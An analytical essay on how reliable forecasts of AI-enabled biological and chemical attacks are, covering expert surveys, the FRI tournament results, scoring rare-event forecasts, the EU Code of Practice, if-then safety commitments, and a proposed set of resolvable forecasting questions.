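The median expert in Lugar's 2005 survey gave a major biological attack a 10% chance of happening within five years, and so expected that it probably wouldn't happen. Arms Control Wonk (2009) misread this when it wrote that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the experts' five-year estimates to be valid.

A single outcome can prove a forecaster wrong only if the forecaster was certain. Someone who told Boddie and colleagues that an attack was 100% likely was wrong. In Lugar's survey, four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question on biological attacks gave 97% or more, which left at most a 3% chance that the decade would pass without one, as it did. A sceptic who said 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance, more than 30 times as high, so it counts heavily against those four forecasts compared with the sceptic's. It counts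 only slightly against the median answer of 20%, which implied an 80% chance of no attack, because the sceptic's 95% is less than 1.2 times that.

Several misses in a row are better evidence than one, provided that the forecasts cover different years. The commission's five years fall within Lugar's ten, so counting both would count the same attack-free years twice. Lugar's survey and the one in *Science* cover consecutive decades, so both can be counted. If their average answers were right, the chance of two decades without a qualifying biological attack was 67.4% × 42.5%, or about 29%. If a sceptic was right to put the risk of an attack at 5% per decade, the chance was 90%. The record therefore favours the sceptic by about 3 to 1, which is enough to suspect that the surveys exaggerated the risk but not to establish it.

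Lugar's survey also included a question about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which provides a better test, though on a different subject. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and no other country had newly acquired them by 2025. For the first five years, 65 of 83 respondents predicted one or two new nuclear states, which was nearly right. For ten years, 69 of 77 predicted at least two, as did 60 of 63 for twenty years. The same community overestimated both attacks and proliferation, and its error on proliferation grew with the length of the forecast.

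These respondents had spent their careers trying to stop the spread of weapons, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on it. Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. His summary may also have made the danger look larger. He suggested that the combined risk of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical attack over ten years was as high as 70%. He said that nobody could calculate this by compounding the four separate risks, because they are not independent, yet compounding the four medians as if they were independent gives 67%. If a group that can carry out one kind of attack is more likely to manage another, the combined risk is lower than 67%.

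Forecasts like these may also help prevent the events they describe. Governments tightened security at laboratories and stores of dangerous material after 2001, and some plots may have failed as a result. This could explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome. But Lugar's experts knew governments were already acting and should have allowed for that in their estimates.

### How little rare events can teach

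Today's epidemic forecasts are much harder to check than the ones above because they concern much rarer events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% in the virology scenario. Suppose someone tried to find out which figure matched the actual risk by waiting. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012.

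| Years without an epidemic | Odds in favour of 0.3% over 1.5% | Probability of 0.3%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 100 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 250 | 21 to 1 | 95% |

One epidemic would be stronger evidence than a century without any. It would be five times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, and it would take another 133 years without an epidemic to cancel that out. The table also makes the method look better than it is by assuming that the true risk stays the same, when AI would have changed the risk many times before anyone had learned what it was in the 2020s.

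A lower threshold makes forecasts only somewhat easier to test. The average answer in the *Science* survey implies a risk of about 8% a year. It would take about forty years without an attack for the evidence to favour a 1% annual risk over an 8% one by 20 to 1.

Judges could test a forecaster on many rare events at once. Suppose the forecaster gave each of 400 unrelated events a 0.3% chance. If those forecasts were accurate, about one event should happen. If the true chances were all 1.5%, about six should. Four or more would be good evidence that the forecaster's numbers were too low. Nobody has compiled such a test for mass-casualty weapons, and probably nobody could, because there aren't 400 unrelated ways for such an attack to happen. Judges could use earthquakes, bank failures and plane crashes instead, but a forecaster who did well on those might still misjudge the chance of a terrorist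 attack.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get around the problem by asking the same people about both the near and the distant future. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants answered alone, then joined teams, read each other's reasons and tried to persuade each other. Three of the 14 biology questions were compulsory.

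Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Forecasting Research Institute staff recruited partly from organisations that study existential risk, and they caution that the group does not represent the field. The table compares the group's median answers with the superforecasters'. The percentages are chances by 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists in biological risk |
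|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |
| Number of biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Number of biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

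The groups' estimates diverged more as the catastrophe became more extreme, from a factor of about 2.5 for the loss of 1% of humanity to a factor of 100 for near-extinction. For attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, the specialists gave the lower estimate.

A forecast of exactly zero such attacks looks odd next to a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills some 80 million people, although one question ends in 2050 and the other in 2100, and only the pathogen question includes accidents. FRI suggests that some participants did not connect their overall estimates to the ways a catastrophe might happen. They may also have read "expected number" as the most likely number. If there is a 10% chance of one attack, the expected number is 0.1, but the most likely number is zero.

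Both groups predicted a sharp break with the past for attacks with at least 1,000 deaths. Most teams could find no earlier case by a terrorist group or other non-state attacker, yet the specialists expected two by 2050 and the superforecasters expected one. No such attack has happened in the four years since then, but that doesn't show which group was closer. If attacks come at a steady rate, the chance of four years without one was 75% under the specialists' forecast and 87% under the superforecasters'.

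Participants disagreed about what to count as well as about the future. Some teams thought a base rate should include only successful attacks, while others wanted to add failed attempts, suspected ones, or cases in which someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have got one. Teams agreed more about natural epidemics. They most often started from a 0.3% to 0.35% yearly chance of an epidemic killing more than 1% of humanity, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, and then lowered it because medicine has improved.

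*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists did not materially change each other's views in four months of debate, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. On extinction from an engineered pathogen, the gap between them widened, as the superforecasters' median forecast fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last while the specialists' rose slightly.

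This result is weak evidence about the effect of debate, however, because FRI kept the questions about the worst biological catastrophes out of the discussions. It feared that written arguments might give attackers ideas, so participants answered these questions privately before and after the tournament. Only seven of the 14 specialists completed the final survey, so the change in their median may reflect who stayed.

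### How the short-term questions came out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, AI and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

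The largest errors were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

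Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A rule that always predicts no attack will score very well until an attack happens. FRI also took the median forecast for each question, which was much more accurate than individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the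 trend rule.

People who had done well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who had done badly. FRI therefore could not use short-term accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose views on the distant future deserved more trust, and the disagreement about engineered pathogens remains as unresolved as it was in 2022.

### Late on tests, high on practical help

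In later studies, forecasters again underestimated AI's progress. Most of FRI's first biology panel expected AI to reach the virology milestone years later than it did. But forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with LLMs in the Active Site trial would succeed, and 5% did.

Both errors could come from assuming that an AI needs a virologist's practical ability to pass a virologists' test. Forecasters who assume this will expect AI to pass late, because that ability seems far off. Once AI passes, they will expect it to help a novice as much as a virologist at the next bench would. Both predictions go wrong because AI can answer the questions without being able to do or teach the practical work.

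The results only partly fit this explanation. Forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve in mathematics, but that error doesn't need an explanation based on laboratory skill, because solving the test problems is the task itself. Part of the error about the trial came from overestimating the novices themselves. Forecasters expected too much even of those without AI, so they would have overestimated the group with AI even if they had thought AI useless. The two biology errors also came from different panels, so they don't show that any one person made both.

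The superforecasters' results suggest another explanation, which is that forecasters expected too much progress where it depends on equipment, materials and practice, and too little on tests that a computer can take. The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts did, both on AI tests in the 2022 tournament and on the Active Site trial. This made them less accurate than the experts on the AI tests, but the most accurate group on the trial, which involved novices growing cells. Their forecasts for carbon removal and hydrogen were too optimistic, but less so than the experts'.

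The evidence on practical help comes from a single trial with models from 2025. If a repeat with current models produced a success rate of 25%, forecasts of practical help would no longer look too high. For now, readers have some reason to expect models to reach a given test score sooner than forecast, and novices to achieve less with those models than forecast.

Specialist knowledge does not reliably correct either error. In the *Science* survey, people with a background in biology rated an attack less likely than others did, and many of the practitioners Olvera interviewed also thought the danger was exaggerated. Yet virologists made the least accurate predictions of the Active Site trial's results.

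### Whether such probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine. Insurers can base probabilities on past cases, and astronomers can base the probability of an asteroid strike on a well-tested theory. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have neither, so they rely on their own judgement. A good record of forecasting elections or prices doesn't show that this judgement is reliable, because nobody can measure skill at predicting events that almost never happen.

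A forecaster can exaggerate every rare danger fivefold and still have an excellent Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose the true chance of each of a hundred disasters is 0.3%, and a forecaster says 1.5% every time. On average, the exaggeration adds 100 × (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.0144, to the forecaster's total penalty. Saying 12% about a single event that then fails to happen adds the same amount.

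Scholars of terrorism add that warnings about bioterrorism have been exaggerated before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that policymakers have generally portrayed bioterrorism as an imminent threat of mass casualties, with little analysis of who the attackers would be or what they would want. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) accused the Graham–Talent commission of exaggerating the threat and proposing the wrong remedies. The practitioners' argument that viruses make poor weapons for almost any aim also supports this view.

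Estimates of the damage are no more reliable. A writer in MIT Technology Review compared seven estimates of the deaths from an anthrax attack and concluded that the data were "too thin" for accurate projections. The lowest estimate alone ranged from zero to 1,440 deaths per kilogram.

Defenders of forecasting answer that a decision about defence assumes some probability of attack even when nobody states one. In a 2005 paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), Pinker called weighing the costs and benefits of defence "a meaningless exercise" without some assessment of how likely an attack is. For example, if a government that cares only about expected cost declines to spend $1 billion a year on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion attack, it is acting as though the yearly chance of that attack were below 0.1%. This is a good reason to discuss probabilities openly, but it doesn't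 make any particular estimate accurate, and a bad estimate can do more harm than admitting ignorance if officials mistake it for a measurement.

Pinker's passage wrongly cites Lugar's 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

A number is also easier to check than a warning in words. Critics could attack the commission's forecast because it gave a date and something close to a probability, while an official can keep calling the threat "imminent" for twenty years. But a number helps only if the forecast defines the event just as clearly, and two of the pre-AI forecasts were too vague to settle whether the chlorine bombs and ricin letters counted.

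The defenders' remaining argument is that short-term questions can be scored, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. This has worked for AI abilities, where the tournament and the virology survey revealed a consistent error within three years that forecasters can now correct for. Scoring hasn't helped in the same way with catastrophes, since FRI's own results showed no link between short-term accuracy and long-term views. No forecaster's record can therefore show that 0.3% is a better estimate than 1.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on that point, and their opponents' data supports it.

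Their claim that only judgement remains is less convincing for biological attacks than for extinction. Righetti bases some of his inputs on natural epidemics and past plots, and a critic can show if one of those inputs is wrong. But his estimates of intent and escalation are still mostly judgement.

Past exaggeration is a good reason to distrust a high estimate from people whose work depends on the threat, especially if they don't explain it, but some critics conclude too much from it. It doesn't show that FRI's 0.3% is too high, because that figure is for far larger events than Lugar's and the commission's estimates, and is several times lower than the yearly equivalents of those estimates. The old record also can't show how AI changes the number of people able to make a weapon, since the attackers of 2005 to 2015 had no help from AI.

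The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is how many international health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people, and both superforecasters and experts expected about two. The answers will show whether people who predict well over eight years have different views about catastrophe from those who predict badly. The first 38 questions covered too short a period to test this.

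## What decisions the forecast can serve, and how to write the questions

A government can sometimes make a good decision without knowing whether the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. If a safeguard is worth its cost at both figures, the government should pay for it, and further research into the exact risk would only delay the safeguard. Other decisions depend on when AI gains a particular ability, or on how much of the risk a safeguard would remove.

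### Three decisions

Suppose a government is considering whether to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, at an assumed cost of $100 million a year. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million for each life saved, so an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $800 billion of damage. Screening is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by at least 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. That means cutting the risk by about 4% if it is 0.3% a year, or by less than 1% if it is 1.5%. A minister who expects screening to stop one attacker in ten can therefore approve it under either estimate.

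In the survey on the laboratory trial, at least a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or lower. At 0.005%, even a perfect programme would prevent only $40 million of damage a year, so a sceptic could still object to paying for it. But if the epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, the programme would break even at that probability by removing a tenth of the risk. A date matters only if screening isn't worth its cost today but would be once AI improves. The government then has to estimate when that will be and start building early enough.

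The most doubtful number is how much screening would achieve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts, favours screening because it makes misuse more expensive and easier to detect, but warns that AI may design dangerous sequences that screening could miss because they don't resemble any known pathogen. Another defence, the American programme BioWatch, was meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities, but natural microbes often set off false alarms and people stopped trusting it. A realistic test of the detectors might have revealed that problem, which a better estimate of the yearly risk would not have done.

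A company about to release a model needs to compare the model's risk with and without each safeguard. Some of the largest uncertainties, such as whether any known virus could start an epidemic, affect both estimates equally, so they don't change which safeguard removes more risk. The company also has to consider what an attacker could get elsewhere, because filters on the new model will prevent fewer attacks if people can already download an equally capable one without safeguards.

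If a company keeps its model on its own servers, it can tighten the filters later, so it mainly needs a forecast for the next few months. If it lets people download the weights, it has to consider the risk for as long as anyone might use the model, including with tools that don't exist yet.

A regulator may want a rule to take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability. To choose the level, the regulator has to decide how much extra risk is too much and estimate which test result corresponds to that much risk. Righetti's model offers such an estimate for one kind of attack. A forecast of when AI will reach the level can help the regulator decide how soon the rule has to be ready, but not where to set the level.

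### What companies and governments already estimate

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by recalling a model.

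Companies that sign the Code must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies.

This is a forecast of ability, so a date makes sense. A company also knows more about its own next model than outsiders do. But it has some control over the answer, because it defines the tier, runs many of the tests and chooses when to train and release models. It can also give a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. The Code requires a safety margin that takes account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose models had reached earlier tiers sooner than it predicted should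 allow a larger margin. This adjustment is possible only if someone keeps the old estimates and compares them with what happened.

According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. An average might be more accurate than any single company's estimate, and it would reveal less about each company's plans. But the companies would need to estimate dates for the same tier. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so an average of their dates would not refer to any one event.

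The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates don't have to be numbers. A company can give a rating such as "moderate", or use a grid that combines an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this kind of estimate a major advance, but overstates the requirement by saying that companies have to quantify probability and severity. Before release, companies must send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. If the report uses only words, the AI Office could not tell whether safeguards had removed half of the risk or nine tenths, because one company could write "unlikely" and mean 0.1% while another meant 10%.

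The AI Office also needs staff who can judge what companies send it. The experts who led the drafting raised this need in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office, and asked for a foresight unit.

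The California law SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In response, Anthropic has published a framework that covers chemical and biological threats. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for Risk Reports, with sections on redactions and external review. Outsiders could check a forecast in such a report only if the company left the event, deadline and probability unredacted.

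Righetti writes that AI that coaches novices in laboratory work and planning would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion. But his own $100 billion estimate is an expected loss per year, calculated by multiplying the damage by a small probability, while OpenAI's figure refers to the damage itself. At his value per life, one epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost about $20 trillion, far above OpenAI's figure whether or not AI was involved. AI changes the probability of such an epidemic, so OpenAI would also have to say what probability of severe harm it is willing to accept.

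His other comparison is with the UK's National Risk Register, where he thinks the same AI would move epidemics started by lone attackers into a more worrying category. A register suits rough estimates because it sorts risks into broad bands, but an estimate can still fall near a boundary. If a band began at 1% a year, Righetti's estimate would be just inside it, and his reviewers' median of 0.6% would be in the band below. Officials should check whether the two bands would lead to different decisions before they argue about the number.

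### Commitments that need no date

A company can also promise to apply certain safeguards if a model passes a given test. Such if-then commitments don't require anyone to predict an attack. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a related promise to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how the rules work, though METR offers it as a template and does not present it as its own recommendation. In its example for cyber-attacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must secure it against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities.

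If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the risk can agree on the rule. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.005% may both accept strict safeguards for a model that can teach novices to make viruses. The sceptic may accept them because she doubts that such a model will ever exist, and if she is right, the rule will impose very little burden.

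Safeguards take time to prepare, and a company can't test a model before training it. The company therefore has to predict what training will produce if it wants to secure the model before developing it. METR's template limits the guesswork by requiring quick tests during development, including each time the effective computing power doubles.

In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran compares looking ahead at AI and biology to weather forecasting, and warns that without it safeguards may target "yesterday's problems". Teran expects automated laboratories with few human staff to spread within 6 to 18 months. These laboratories will need built-in safety checks because fewer people will be there to notice dangerous work. The checks take time to design and install, so engineers can't wait to start until a model passes a test.

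A company can allow for the delay by setting a lower score as its trigger for preparing safeguards. Suppose it tests its models every six months and needs nine months to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test, and the safeguards are ready 15 months later. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by about 17 points in the 19 months to November 2026, or 0.9 points a month. At that pace, it would rise by nearly 14 points in 15 months. To have safeguards ready by the time a model scored 75%, the company would have to set its trigger at about 61%, which the leading models have already reached. If progress were twice as fast, it would have to set the trigger at about 48%.

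The company still needs to forecast progress, but only over the next 15 months, and it can check that forecast against later scores. Choosing the trigger also involves a judgement about risk, because a company has reason to want safeguards ready at 75% rather than 95% only if it believes that a model scoring 75% could already be dangerous.

If the forecast is wrong and the safeguards are late, the company's last resort is to halt, as it promised. Because this is its most expensive promise to keep, the company has a motive to find an innocent explanation for a worrying test result.

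### Forecasts that change what happens

If a forecast persuades a government to act and the action works, the forecast may look like a false alarm. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to pass protective laws before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity.

One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each policy. Forecasters could estimate the chance of an epidemic in 2029 if Congress makes DNA screening compulsory by the end of 2027, and the chance if it doesn't. Judges would score only the forecast whose condition came true. This condition is easy to check, unlike the Graham–Talent commission's condition that the world act "decisively".

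A forecast of low risk can also lead a company to drop a safeguard, which may raise the risk above the forecast. If the forecast assumed that present safeguards would stay in place, it isn't grounds for removing them.

### Secrecy and independence

A precise question can help an attacker. A question such as "Will AI help someone evade the screening for this agent by 2028?" suggests which agent to choose and where the defences are weak, and a forecaster's written reasons may reveal more. In discussing such information hazards, the Federation of American Scientists points out that an AI model could memorise a dangerous method from a published paper. Participants at its meeting suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with selected people. A forecasting group could likewise publish the event, the deadline and the probability, but keep the agents and methods in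 a private annex.

Readers can't check reasoning that is kept in a restricted annex, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people reasons they can examine. Independent reviewers could read the annex and publish their own probabilities. This would be a weaker check than open criticism, but better than asking the public to trust the forecaster.

Intelligence agencies and AI companies keep much of the evidence secret, and what does become public often arrives late. One participant at the Federation's meeting said that research shaping policy in 2025 came out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

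Forecasters may also have a stake in the answer, or depend on people who do. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded the Federation of American Scientists' report, and a member of its staff wrote one of the background papers. GovAI advises AI companies. Under the EU Code, companies forecast their own progress, and a company might predict a late date to postpone expensive safeguards or an early one to impress investors.

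The field is also small. Righetti thanks Roger Brent, Seth Donoughe, Alex Kleinman and Ezra Karger, who between them worked on the RAND paper about current models, the first survey of biology experts, the Active Site trial and the 2022 forecasting tournament. He also thanks Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Commission's Code, for edits. These connections don't make the forecasts wrong, but a government that relies on them should commission at least one estimate from people outside this group.

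### How wording decided the LEAP question

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. The outcome may depend on the question's wording, which counted only safety-based restrictions on a system's initial public release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

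If the question had been about restricting access to a model, the event would probably have happened within two days of the survey, years before the median date. Forecasters who expected nothing until 2034 would have looked badly wrong, though they may still be right under the actual wording.

The directive applied only to foreign nationals and relied on export-control law. Even if it had come before the release, the judges might have had to decide whether a partial ban restricts a "public release" and whether the ban was imposed for safety reasons.

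Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the Commission's new powers under the AI Act. But a recall under those powers also comes after release, so forecasters who had one in mind were predicting an event that the question excludes. Those who expected a later date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a model rather than whether a company may release it. The directive, though severe, fits that argument.

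The Institute had a good reason to ask about the initial release, since a later restriction may be useless if people have already downloaded the weights. But a company that sells access to its models abroad needs to plan for events like the directive, so the two purposes need separate questions. Before asking either question, the organisers could test the wording on invented cases, such as a partial ban, a recall, or a delay that a government requests in private. If two judges disagree about a case, the question needs rewriting.

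### Six questions instead of one

"When will AI enable weapons of mass destruction?" combines several questions that need different forecasts. The set below shows one way to separate them as of late 2026, and other thresholds would be just as defensible.

| Subject | Question, with threshold and deadline | Resolution criterion | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Will any model score at least 75% on the Virology Capabilities Test by 31 December 2027? | SecureBio's published score on the full test, leaving out refused questions | Whether to bring forward the next laboratory trial |
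| Effect on novices | Will a trial that reports by 31 December 2028 find that AI raises novices' success by at least 15 percentage points? | Main result of a randomised trial with at least 150 people, Active Site's three core tasks and models from late 2026 or after; void if no such trial reports | Whether companies need stricter safeguards and should withhold weights |
| Safeguards | Will at least 19 of 20 DNA suppliers refuse every dangerous test order in 2028? | A government tester picks the suppliers at random, uses a confidential list of orders and publishes only the count; void if no test takes place | Whether to make screening compulsory or enforce it better |
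| Attempts | Will prosecutors in the US, the UK or the EU bring charges in at least three unrelated cases in 2027 and 2028 over attempts to make a nerve agent or a contagious virus as a weapon? | Charges made public by 31 December 2028; judges record any use of AI separately | How much to spend on finding plots, and whether AI companies must report suspicious users |
| Chemical attack | Will a chemical attack by anyone other than a state kill at least 50 people in 2028? | Official count of deaths from the chemical itself within 30 days | Stocks of antidotes and training for emergency services |
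| Epidemic | Will a human-caused epidemic that begins in 2028 kill at least 100,000 people by the end of 2030? | Majority vote by five scientists, chosen beforehand, on the origin by the end of 2035; void if they can't decide | Spending on vaccines and disease monitoring |

Neither question about harm mentions AI. To estimate AI's effect, forecasters would answer both questions under three assumptions: the trial finds an increase of at least 15 points, it finds a smaller increase, or it finds the large increase but DNA suppliers pass their test. Comparing the first two answers gives a rough estimate of how much AI adds to the risk, and comparing the first and third gives a rough estimate of how much screening reduces it. The organisers should ask again after the trial reports, because forecasters may change their answers once they know the result.

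All six questions have weak points. At the recent pace, the best virology score would reach about 73% by the end of 2027, so the answer to the first question is uncertain enough to be worth forecasting. But a high score is only weak evidence of what novices can do, and it tells us nothing about nerve agents. The trial and the DNA test don't cover chemistry either, so criminal cases are the set's only early warning for chemical weapons.

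The trial question can be answered only if someone pays for another trial. With about 75 people in each group, chance could also affect the result. If AI raised success by exactly 15 points, the trial would find an increase of at least 15 only about half the time. If AI had no effect, an increase that large would almost never appear. A "yes" would therefore be strong evidence that AI helps, while a "no" would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

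If 19 out of 20 DNA suppliers pass, an attacker needs to find only the one that fails. Even if all 20 passed, that would not prove the industry is safe, because if 5% of all suppliers were careless, a random sample of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time.

The number of criminal cases depends on detection and secrecy as well as on how many people try. Charges don't prove guilt. The question also doesn't cover plots in countries such as India.

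The two questions about harm will very probably resolve as "no" and so reveal little about the forecasters' skill, but they belong in the set because budgets depend on the answers. Both would miss an anthrax attack that killed 500 people, because it would count as neither a chemical attack nor an epidemic.
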